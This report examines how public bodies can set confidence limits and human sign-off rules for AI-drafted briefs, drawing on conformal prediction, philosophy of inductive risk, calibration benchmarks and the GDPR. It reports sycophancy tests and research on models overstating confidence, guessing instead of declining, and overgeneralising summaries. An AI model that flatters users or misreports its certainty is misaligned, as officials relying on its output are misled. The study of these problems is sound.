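A department that doesn't trust a model's stated probabilities can build an error range from the model's past mistakes. In one method, conformal prediction, the user chooses an error level α, such as 0.1, and gets a range or set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the truth with probability at least 1 − α, however poor the model is. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the ranges are wider for poorer models.

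Suppose a department has 99 past forecasts from one model, all for traffic schemes whose results it now knows. It calculates how far each forecast missed, sorts the misses from smallest to largest, and takes the 90th, which is, say, 8 percentage points. When the model forecasts that a new scheme will cut traffic by 20%, the department reports a range of 12% to 28%. If the new scheme is like the old ones, its miss is equally likely to fall at any place in a ranking of all 100 misses, so the range has a 90% chance of containing the actual result. The range is 16 percentage points wide, so a department that refused any range wider than 10 points would withhold this forecast.

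In general, with *n* past cases, the department takes the miss whose rank is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the standard proof. If that rank is higher than *n*, the range must include every possible value. A 95% guarantee therefore needs at least 19 past cases, and a policy that few cities have tried may have fewer.

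The guarantee holds on average over cases like the past ones, but reliability can vary widely among them. If 80 of 100 schemes are in big cities and the ranges always contain the truth there, the ranges can miss it for half of the 20 schemes in small towns and still be right 90% of the time. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, note that an exact guarantee for each individual case is impossible without assumptions about the data, and look for guarantees weaker than that but stronger than the average one. A gate that releases only forecasts with narrow ranges selects a subset, and the 90% average need not hold within it.

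The condition that new cases resemble old ones is called exchangeability, which roughly means that the order of the cases carries no information. It can fail when a model's settings change, even if the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small language models on a hard multiple-choice exam, aiming for answer sets that contained the correct answer 90% of the time. They varied two settings that operators often change after testing: how much the model's numbers are rounded to save memory, and the "temperature", which controls how strongly the model favours its most probable answer. The sets contained the correct answer 90.2% of the time when the settings were the same in calibration and use, but 63.9% on average when they differed. The worst mismatches averaged 50.8%.

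On another of the four tests, the average stayed within a few points of the target, so the damage is hard to predict. Calibrating under every setting and then using the most cautious threshold restored the target almost everywhere, but made the answer sets larger. These were small models answering questions with fixed options, so the figures may not apply to a leading model that writes briefs. For any model, though, the mathematical guarantee covers the model together with its settings. If a supplier changes the settings, the department's limit no longer rests on the evidence that justified it.

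A conformal filter can split a written answer into single claims, score each one and delete those below a threshold. At a 90% target, at least 90% of the filtered answers should contain no false claim. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* on biographies, mathematics problems and questions people had typed into search engines, giving the models reference texts to work from. When they calibrated the filter on claims written by a different model, accuracy could fall below the target, with the largest drop in mathematics. Accuracy also fell sharply when they planted plausible false claims in the answers. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data restored accuracy, but the filter then left many more answers empty.

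An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. At strict targets, the filter often met its guarantee by deleting nearly everything useful. The cost model gives such an answer no value, the same as one the gate withheld. A department that reports only the accuracy of what it releases could therefore report high accuracy while its officials get no help.

### Who decides how much harm an error does

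Chow's rule leaves *t* to the operator, and conformal prediction leaves α to the user. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists should make this kind of choice. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they can't avoid it:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely.
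3. To accept one, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious, morally, a mistake would be.

It follows that scientists make moral judgments in their work as scientists. Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug contains no lethal amount of a poison with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. People would demand more evidence about the drug. In the cost model, *H* is larger for the drug, so the limit is higher. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk, and this reasoning is called the argument from inductive risk.

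An official who approves an AI summary of vaccine evidence accepts it in Rudner's sense, and so applies some value of *H*, perhaps without noticing. Rudner thought scientists would become more objective by stating such judgments precisely. For a gate, that would mean publishing the limit and the reasons for it.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument from the final verdict to earlier stages of research. Her main example is a 1978 study of whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers three times over twelve years and counted different numbers of tumours. The third time, seven experts settled disagreements by majority vote. Calling every borderline growth harmless makes dioxins look safer and risks weak regulation, while calling every borderline growth cancerous risks needless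 costs for industry. Hiding the doses from the pathologists could not fully solve this problem, because the heavily dosed rats had visibly poisoned livers.

Interpreting the counts also required choosing whether to assume a safe threshold. Rats on the lowest dose had no significant excess of cancer, which might mean that dioxins are harmless below some dose. But with only 50 rats in each group, the study could not have detected a rise of one percentage point, which would matter greatly in a population of millions. According to Douglas, countries that assumed a safe threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

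The same problem affects *p*. To estimate how reliable a model is, someone has to mark its past answers right or wrong. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test summaries are clearly right, 40 are clearly wrong and 60 are borderline. Counting the borderline ones as right gives a reliability of 96%, and counting them as wrong gives 90%. With a limit of 0.95, whether the model passes depends on how lenient the markers are. So if Douglas is right, it isn't enough for a minister to choose the limit and leave the "technical" measurement to the supplier.

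### Reporting probabilities instead

*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) rejects Rudner's first premise. Jeffrey argues that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and let others decide what to do with those probabilities. In his example, the hypothesis is that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus, and a doctor wants to vaccinate a child while a vet wants to vaccinate a pet monkey. The evidence may be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so no single decision to accept the hypothesis can suit both. Applying the child's standard to both would needlessly deny the monkey its vaccine. If the scientist reports the probability, the doctor and the vet can each apply their own *H*.

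For AI outputs, this would mean that the uncertainty must still be stated, but with no general limit on it. At least, it is a reason not to give a chatbot one limit for a whole government, since the same statement about traffic might be used as background for a speech or as the basis for building a billion-pound tunnel.

Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 0.9 means accepting the hypothesis that it is 0.9, so the scientist must still judge whether the evidence for that hypothesis is sufficient. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted this among the most serious difficulties for his view and conceded that the difficulties might be fatal to it. He also admitted that his view doesn't match scientific practice, since textbooks state the laws of electromagnetism without giving them probabilities.

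Douglas makes two further objections to leaving the consequences to the users. People treat what scientists say as authoritative, so scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable harm their errors cause. Users also never learn about choices such as how to classify a borderline tumour, so they can't correct for them. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele argues on practical grounds that advisers can't avoid value judgments when they communicate results to policymakers.

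In vaccine cases like Jeffrey's, the person who sets the standard is close to the one who bears the risk. This is often not true in public policy. If an official relies on a wrong congestion forecast, half a million commuters pay the charge, while the official may suffer some embarrassment. Officials who set their own limits may choose a value of *H* that reflects their own risks and deadlines.

### Hedged advice

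*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) tries to keep moral judgments out of scientific advice without relying on probabilities. The value-free ideal says that moral and political values should play no part in justifying scientific findings. Betz supports it on democratic grounds, arguing that elected institutions should set a society's goals and don't fully do so if experts build their own values into the facts. *Du Bois' democratic defence of the value free ideal* (2017) finds a related argument in the work of the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who thought that public trust in science depended on the ideal.

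According to Betz, the argument from inductive risk rests on the false premise that advisers must choose between plain statements such as "dioxins cause cancer" and "dioxins do not cause cancer". They can instead report a range, say that an outcome is possible, or make the finding conditional on an assumption. They can keep weakening a doubtful statement until it is as certain as the fact that plutonium is toxic. Politicians then decide how much risk to take. He points to guidance from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. The guidance distinguishes six levels of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution, and specifies what kind of statement each level supports.

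Douglas had already objected that advisers must still judge whether their account of the uncertainty is accurate enough. Betz quotes her claim that "the judgment that some uncertainty is not important is always a moral judgment", and replies that a weak enough statement leaves no doubt that matters in practice. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a response to Betz, argues that the IPCC still has to "translate" its claims and that the argument from inductive risk still applies to its work.

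Betz is probably right that some hedged statement is always safe to make, but the conformal filter shows that hedging gains certainty by giving up content. An adviser who says only that a road charge "may reduce traffic" will never be wrong but will rarely be useful. Many statements fall between that and "15 to 25 per cent", and someone has to choose among them based on what the minister needs and how much harm a mistake would do. Betz does note that critics who think value-free advice leads to worse decisions offer little detailed evidence for it.

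His division of labour is still a good starting point for a government's own AI outputs. Elected politicians, or a body that answers to them, would set *H* and *B* for each kind of use, and technical staff would estimate *p*, *d* and *f*. To address Douglas's objection, the staff would also publish how they marked borderline answers and how the result changes if they mark them the other way. In the example of the 1,000 summaries, they would report a range of 90 to 96 per cent, so politicians would know that the model might miss a limit of 0.95.

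Politicians may also be tempted to lower the limit for advice they like. This is harder if they must set the limit for a whole class of decisions before anyone has seen the output. A minister who set a limit of 0.95 for all forecasts used in road pricing would have to explain in public why a welcome forecast at 0.90 should be used.

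## Whether AI systems can say how uncertain they are

A minister who has set a confidence limit of 0.95 still needs someone to estimate whether a given output reaches it. For a language model's answer, an official can do this in four main ways: ask the model how sure it is, read the probabilities it computes as it writes, ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree, or check how often the model has been right on similar questions.

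A model's stated confidence should be calibrated, and it should also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which researchers call discrimination. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a model that attaches its overall accuracy to every answer is calibrated but doesn't discriminate, like a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning in a place where it rains on 30% of days. If the model is right 80% of the time and always gives 80% as its confidence, a limit of 95% blocks all its answers, and a limit of 75% releases them all, including the fifth that are wrong.

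### Asking the model

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test of 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people are.

The researchers varied the difficulty without changing the type of question by asking the models to guess when a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, and how likely the guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the real probabilities. For the one-year margin, the models gave an average probability of 34%, when the real figure was under 10%. Across the whole set of questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged about 4 percentage points for models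 trained to reason step by step, compared with 15 for ordinary chat models.

Because of this pattern, a release gate with a single uncertainty limit would let through too many answers to hard questions and hold back too many answers to easy ones, and the questions that reach a minister are probably not easy.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 somewhat newer models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some had answers that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They used the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and honestly says "25%" each time scores 0.1875.

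The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, the score a model would get by claiming certainty on every question and getting 37% of them wrong. It was among the newest models tested, so a department can't assume that upgrading to a newer model will give it better confidence estimates. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, but one person's score is weak evidence of how people in general would do.

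Refusing to answer is not a reliable sign of doubt either. Most refusals in this test were to questions about the exact words of well-known books, and most of those refusals were about copyright. A gate that treated every refusal as low confidence would misclassify these.

### Reading the model's probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each possible next token. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.97 when answering a yes-or-no question, an official who can see that number doesn't need to ask the model how sure it is.

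Evidence seems to conflict on whether token probabilities indicate a model's uncertainty better than its stated confidence does. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that token probabilities separate right from wrong answers substantially better. Small models (3 to 9 billion parameters) state near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. But the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes research in which the stated confidence of models trained on human feedback was more reliable than their output probabilities.

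Both can be true, because one result concerns discrimination and the other may largely concern calibration. A department with a record of past answers can correct poor calibration. If answers given a probability of 0.97 turn out right 85% of the time, it can read 0.97 as 0.85. The survey lists standard methods for such corrections. These methods cannot separate a right answer from a wrong one if both were given the same probability. A department that keeps records should therefore prefer the measure that discriminates better, even if its raw values are too high.

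Models may also contain better information about their own accuracy than they report. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in the models' internal activity that was almost unrelated to the confidence they stated. Adjusting the stated figure to match the internal signal cut the calibration error considerably. The adjustment requires access to the model's internals, which companies often don't give, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that many don't offer token probabilities either. A government that buys AI systems on a large scale could make such access a condition of the contract.

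Token probabilities have a more basic weakness in a long brief because they measure wording as well as content. A true sentence about congestion may have a low probability only because the model could have phrased it in many other ways.

### Asking again

An official might ask a model the same question ten times and, if nine of the answers agree, take 0.9 as its confidence. This method works with any model but takes ten times the computation, and it catches only errors that vary from one attempt to the next.

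*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The researchers gave every question to the models six times and calculated two kinds of score. The first is the chance that a single answer is right. The second is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of the four questions in a family four times.

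The best five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 86% on the stricter score. A model that was right 97% of the time, with mistakes scattered at random, would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time. The models did better because their mistakes were concentrated on particular questions.

That concentration makes it harder to find errors by asking again. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model, was right on 97.8% of single tries. Over four tries, it got 97.9% of the questions right at least once and 97.5% right every time. Nearly all its errors therefore came on questions it never got right, and repetition would expose them only if the wrong answers differed from each other. The weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, got 84% right at least once and 53% right every time, so many of its errors came on questions it sometimes got right. Repetition is therefore a better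 check on weak models than on the strong ones a ministry is likely to use.

These percentages don't carry over directly to policy briefs, because the researchers chose questions that at least one model had already answered wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. On question families with only text, the nine leading models scored between 83% and 97% on the stricter measure. A single person got 91% of the original questions right.

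### The record on similar questions

A track record measures how often a model answered similar questions correctly, without requiring a judgment about what the model "knows". However, a model can answer some questions correctly and still fail a similar one. Kelly and colleagues found that when one of the top 12 models failed any of the four versions of a question, it usually failed only one. Success on three versions is therefore weak evidence that a model will answer the fourth correctly.

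People are also poor at predicting which questions a model will answer correctly. Across 19 categories of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so the models tended to do worse where people did better. An official who sees a chatbot answer a few simple questions correctly can't safely assume it will answer other simple questions correctly, because questions that seem similar to a person may not be similar for the model. Testing the chatbot on a random sample of real requests from officials is safer.

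Tests of factual recall show that leading models behave very differently when they don't know something. Artificial Analysis uses *AA-Omniscience v1.1* to test models on questions in fields such as law, health and business, and reports what it calls a hallucination rate. This is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and admissions of ignorance. It measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it should have declined to answer.

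The firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). It reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum reasoning effort and Carbon at high effort. Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort, so the rate depends on the settings as well as the model.

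The 59% is a guessing rate, which is the share of questions a model can't answer correctly that it answers anyway. It is not the share of the model's answers that are wrong, and a model with a lower guessing rate can have a larger share of wrong answers. In an invented example, two models are each asked 100 questions. The first answers 80 correctly and 10 wrongly and declines the other 10, so its guessing rate is 50% (10 of 20) and 11% of its answers are wrong (10 of 90). The second answers 40 correctly and 6 wrongly and declines the other 54, so its guessing rate is only 10% (6 of 60), but 13% of its answers are wrong (6 of 46).

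The firm also publishes a net score, in which a right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and an abstention earns nothing (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Claude Fable 5.2 currently has the highest score, 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly. It must therefore get about 12% wrong, so it guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer. This scoring amounts to a confidence target of 0.5. If an error did 19 times as much harm as a right answer did good, as in the earlier example of ministerial briefs, the same answers would score −149, far below the zero it would get by abstaining on every question.

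Developers can reduce guessing quickly. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, with no loss of accuracy. The rate was 59% for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, but this may not mean that guessing got worse, because in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that models had largely mastered.

### Hurricanes, where the figures work

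Few users of language models can match the US National Hurricane Center's record of checking forecasts against outcomes. The center forecasts the position and strength of every active storm every six hours, for up to five days ahead, and after the season compares each forecast with what the storm did. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) covers 240 Atlantic forecasts from 2025. Official forecasts of a storm's position two days ahead were off by an average of 53 nautical miles, compared with 191 for a simple statistical method that ignores the current state of the atmosphere.

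In 2025 the NHC used AI-based weather models in its live operations for the first time. Forecasters consult them alongside models that solve the equations of the atmosphere, then issue their own forecast. On the same Atlantic forecasts, Google DeepMind's model missed by 41 nautical miles at two days and the official forecast by 49. At five days the official forecast was slightly better, missing by 169 nautical miles compared with 173 for DeepMind's model. DeepMind's lead has since grown. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by early September the model's track errors across the Atlantic and Pacific were up to 30% smaller than the NHC's for five-day forecasts.

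The NHC's science officer, Wallace Hogsett, says in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the official forecast is more skilful and consistent than any single model. For Atlantic storm tracks, that was true of the individual models compared from 2023 to 2025, but DeepMind's model was not among them. Consistency is the better argument for the official forecast. Lowry explains that models can swing back and forth from one run to the next, while forecasters adjust gradually because officials can't plan an evacuation around a forecast that changes every six hours. The NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts consistent.

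The NHC uses its past errors to draw the "cone" on its maps, which shows where the centre of a storm will probably go. For each forecast time, it draws a circle just large enough to contain two-thirds of its errors from the previous five years. In the Atlantic in 2026, the radius is 62 nautical miles at two days and 200 at five. This method resembles the earlier one for traffic forecasts and has the same limitation, because the circles are the same size for a steady storm as for an erratic one.

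Error ranges based on past forecasts can also be too narrow for current ones. Many storms strengthened unusually fast in 2025, and three-day forecasts of Atlantic wind speed missed by 15.8 knots on average, compared with 10.9 over the previous five seasons.

Human forecasters also state the chance that a patch of disturbed weather will become a tropical storm, and the NHC checks those figures in the same way. Cangialosi and colleagues report that the two-day probabilities for the Atlantic in 2025 were generally well calibrated, though slightly too low between 70% and 90%, and that the seven-day probabilities were too low between 10% and 30%. Readers of next year's forecasts can allow for these errors. As far as the public record shows, no comparable table exists for the chatbots that draft ministerial briefs, though a department could start one.

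### Policy advice, where a single figure fails

A recommendation to introduce a road charge has almost none of these advantages. A city may face the decision once in a generation, the results take years to appear, and nobody can observe what traffic would have been without the charge.

A longer record would help with the forecast that traffic will fall by 15 to 25 per cent, but not with the value judgment behind "the city should introduce the charge". A claim of 90 per cent confidence in the whole recommendation mixes the two, and no later result could show whether the 90 per cent was right.

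The brief can instead state what would change the advice. Suppose the charge saves commuters time worth £100 million a year and costs poorer drivers £60 million. The charge is worthwhile unless the minister values a pound lost by a poorer driver at more than about 1.7 times a pound gained by the average commuter. A minister can disagree with the advice over that weighting without disputing the facts, which a confidence figure wouldn't allow.

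Framing is harder to express in numbers. Every sentence in the brief could be true, yet it might compare a road charge with a tram line and never mention cheaper bus fares. The repeated questioning suggested earlier for regulators can help here too, if the department also varies the apparent politics of the person asking, as AlgorithmWatch did. If the recommendation changes often, the department has good reason to distrust it, but a recommendation that never changes may only reflect a constant slant.

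Governments could make more of their advice measurable by turning its factual parts into forecasts with dates, such as "peak traffic will be at least 15% lower a year after the charge begins". Over some years, these forecasts would build a track record across many policies.

### How uncertainty gets lost before it reaches the reader

A summary may drop the limits that a study states carefully. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions broader than the source supported, as when "the drug helped the patients in this trial" becomes "the drug helps patients". Most of the models overgeneralised in this way even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. In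 a direct comparison, the odds of an overgeneralised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

Those models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. But newer models in the study tended to do worse than earlier ones, so progress in general ability didn't fix the problem by itself. A confidence figure can also miss this kind of error. A model may be rightly confident that the trial found a benefit, but its summary is still misleading because it leaves out who benefited.

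Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers after reading them. Readers added a further distortion by overestimating the models' accuracy when they saw the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people estimated accuracy more closely and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

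This suggests that stating doubt in the text itself can work, provided the model's confidence is worth conveying. Models differ a lot in how they express doubt. Kelly and colleagues found that on questions they failed in Humanity's First Exam, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or gave alternative answers in 39% of cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. They didn't count hedges in correct answers, so Anthropic's models may have been better at noticing their errors or may just hedge more. An official who switches from one company's chatbot to another's could easily mistake a difference in style for a difference in reliability.

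Even a well-founded figure can mislead readers who don't know what it means. PreventionWeb quotes a National Hurricane Center (NHC) meteorologist as saying that people were surprised when hurricanes moved outside the forecast cone, although a cone that covers two-thirds of past errors should miss about a third of the time. In 2026 the NHC is testing a wider version, and its *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic* says a storm's centre should stay within each of the new cone's ellipses 90% of the time.

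### What a government could require now

The available methods support different statements for different outputs:

| Output | Statement that a government could require | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated forecast, such as traffic or demand | An error range from past misses, with the share of misses it covers and the number of cases behind it | Whether this case is unusual |
| Short factual answer | The error rate on a random sample of the department's own past questions, and the share the model declined | Whether this answer is one of the wrong ones |
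| Score used to rank applications | How often past cases with a similar score turned out as predicted | How much priority a given need deserves |
| Summary of research | For each main claim, whom the study covered, how large the effect was and what doubts its authors stated | Whether the studies themselves are right |
| Policy recommendation | Ranges for the factual claims, and the value judgments that would reverse the advice, with no overall confidence figure | Whether the brief omitted a better option |

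A numerical limit can apply directly to forecasts, factual answers and scores. For a research summary, it can apply to the share of claims that match their sources, which someone can check claim by claim.

Each statement should name the model, its settings and the date of the test, and should lapse when the supplier changes the model or its settings. If a department had measured GPT-5.6 Sol's guessing rate and kept using that figure after moving to GPT-6 Astra, the figure would have been almost twice the new model's rate. This error would have made officials too cautious, but after the next upgrade an outdated figure could just as easily make them not cautious enough.

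## What makes a human approval more than a formality

After a department states how uncertain a brief is, a named person still has to decide whether to release it. If a manager opens the brief ten minutes before a deadline, reads the summary and signs, the value of that signature depends on what the department wanted it for.

### Four purposes of a sign-off

A department may want an approver to find errors, take responsibility, give the decision democratic authority, or be someone whom affected people can challenge. An approval can succeed at one of these and fail at another. An analyst who corrects the traffic forecast in a brief has found an error, but she has no democratic authority to choose between a road charge and a tram line. The minister who approves the charge has that authority, even if he could never have found the error. A head of department who signs 400 benefit refusals unread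 takes responsibility for them but finds no errors. A caseworker may check a refusal carefully, but the applicant will struggle to challenge it if the letter gives no reasons and no address for an appeal.

The purposes also differ in when a person has to act. To prevent harm, a reviewer has to find an error before release. But a department can assign responsibility by a standing rule, a parliament can authorise a whole class of decisions by law, and people can challenge a decision only after it is made. So anyone who wants a person to read every output before release has to justify this mainly by the need to find errors, or else explain why the other purposes require it too.

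### What the approver needs

A human approval is more than a formality if the approver could have refused and would have done so for a good enough reason. This requires competence in the subject, enough time, information about how the output was produced, the power to refuse, and a record of what the approver did that others can see.

Helming and Marsh, whose guidelines for AlgorithmWatch are the source of the congestion example, describe an approver without competence as someone who accepts a chatbot's argument because it seems convincing and can't say which claim, if wrong, would change the conclusion. Helming and Marsh advise sending the output to an expert in the field where possible.

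If a brief takes 20 minutes to check properly, a manager who receives 30 a day needs ten hours to check them all. She will skim them even if the policy requires a full check.

The power to refuse is harder to observe, because an approver may formally have it but be afraid to use it. The number of refusals is a clue. In the earlier example, 5% of briefs were wrong, and the reviewer stopped 60% of those and 2% of the good ones. That reviewer refuses about 5 briefs in 100 and has less than a 1% chance of approving 100 in a row. If a manager has never sent anything back, her department should find out whether her briefs were unusually good.

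### Seven steps for a ministerial brief

The guidelines by Helming and Marsh turn these conditions into a procedure for officials and politicians who use chatbots:

1. Staff decide whether the guidelines apply. They do if the chatbot could affect the goal, whose interests count most, the account of causes, the options considered or the reasons given. Copying data from documents into a table usually falls outside, though someone should still check the copying.
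2. The team names one owner, who does the work and is responsible for what it takes from the chatbot, and a second person to check it.
3. Both learn how a chatbot can narrow the framing of an issue or steer a conclusion.
4. The owner challenges the chatbot's answers by varying the prompts, talking to human experts and searching the literature in the ordinary way.
5. The owner keeps a short record of what the chatbot contributed, what the team accepted or doubted, and which other framings it considered.
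6. The checker reads the record and, if it is not good enough, sends the work back for more of steps 4 and 5.
7. From time to time, the team goes through a sample of outputs and records, looks for recurring problems and updates its training.

The guidelines illustrate this with invented scenes in a transport department. Alex, who is responsible for the brief, lists the people with a stake in congestion before opening a chatbot, so that Alex's manager, Morgan, can later see what the chatbot changed. Morgan still finds that the chatbot had too much influence on the shortlist of options, so Morgan decides to ask outside experts for their own proposals before showing them the department's. Checking the facts would not have led to that decision, because every claim in the shortlist might have been true.

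In a later scene, the team reviews six traffic briefs together. The chatbots usually started with congestion pricing, mentioned retailers and disability groups only when someone asked about them, and were quick to claim a consensus. A manager who approves one brief at a time would probably not notice these patterns, so the last step can reveal errors that the sixth step can't.

Two of the suggested checks are swap tests, in which the owner changes one thing in the prompt and checks whether the answer changes. The first tests for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. The owner asks a similar question but states a different concern or audience, then compares the recommendations. AlgorithmWatch's two emails about AI regulation, described earlier, were a test of this kind. The second tests for bias against sources. The owner submits the same argument three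 times, first attributed to a campaign group, then to a think tank, and then with no name attached.

Sometimes a chatbot should change its answer, however. When Alex stops asking for the "best" approach and asks for one that limits costs for low-income commuters, the chatbot rightly switches from a road charge to public transport, because Alex has asked a different question. It is worrying if the answer to a purely factual question, such as how much a road charge cuts traffic, depends on the politics of the person asking. Similarly, the name of a source shouldn't affect how a chatbot rates the logic of an argument, but it may be a good reason to trust or distrust unpublished data.

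These steps do most for democratic authority. A minister who reads only that congestion pricing is "the most efficient solution" may approve a judgment about efficiency and fairness without realizing it. If the brief includes the alternatives, she can make that judgment herself.

Step 6 of the procedure is weak because the checker relies on a record written by the person being checked. Helming and Marsh want at least a "trace" of the prompts, the checks and the resulting changes before anyone approves a brief, but a hurried owner can fill one in afterwards. Software that saved the prompts automatically would help. The scenes are invented, so they explain the method but are not evidence that it produces better briefs.

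### Oregon's form

The US state of Oregon asks much less of its staff. Its *Human in the loop documentation* (16 June 2026) requires a responsible person to confirm that the facts in an output are right, that it suits its purpose and that they are prepared to answer for it. For low-risk internal uses, the reviewer scans the output and verifies the facts that would cause harm if wrong, such as names, dates, amounts and policy references. Before release, the reviewer should be able to say, "If this is wrong, it's on me", and be content with that.

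Agencies often count an existing approval, such as sending a document or closing a support ticket, as the human review, and keep a separate log only where they think it appropriate. This saves paperwork, but it doesn't show whether the official checked an email carefully or even read it. Higher-risk uses need a more detailed plan, with specific safeguards.

Oregon's form is mainly about catching errors and taking responsibility, and it gives both jobs to one reviewer. Helming and Marsh split them between the owner and the checker. This adds a second person who has less reason to defend the work. But each person may assume the other has looked, so Helming and Marsh's guidelines require a single owner.

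For repetitive work, such as turning scanned pages into text, Oregon accepts sampling, so a reviewer can approve a whole batch after checking part of it. The sample size then matters a great deal. A reviewer who checks 50 of 10,000 scanned forms and finds no mistakes can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6% of the forms contain one. Nearly 600 forms could still contain mistakes, and she would be responsible for all of them. To bring the figure below 1%, she would have to check about 300 forms and find no mistakes.

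### When a score is already the decision

European law has a stricter test for decisions about individuals. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

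An organisation might try to escape this rule by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a related problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it disclosed her score and roughly how it calculates such scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

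In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that when the credit agency SCHUFA produced a credit score, that was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The CJEU added that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't know how the score was calculated.

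So a bank employee's signature would have shown who took the final step, but OQ would still have had nobody who could explain the refusal. The ruling places the duty on the organisation that has the information. It left the German court to decide whether a German law on credit scoring met the conditions for an exception.

The judgment sets no percentage at which people draw "strongly" on a score, and the rate of agreement is a poor measure of how much they rely on it. If a score and a careful caseworker are each right 95% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on about 90% of yes-or-no decisions, even if the caseworker never sees the score. A better test is to hide the score in a random sample of cases. If caseworkers refuse 95% of low-scoring applicants when they can see the score but only 30% when they can't, most of those refusals are due to the score.

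Article 22 of the GDPR does not always require a person to approve a decision beforehand. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision, and the CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must provide the same. A government can therefore lawfully automate a benefit decision and involve an official only if the claimant objects. The article also does not cover most policy advice. A brief that leads to a road charge, for example, may affect half a million commuters without evaluating any of them individually.

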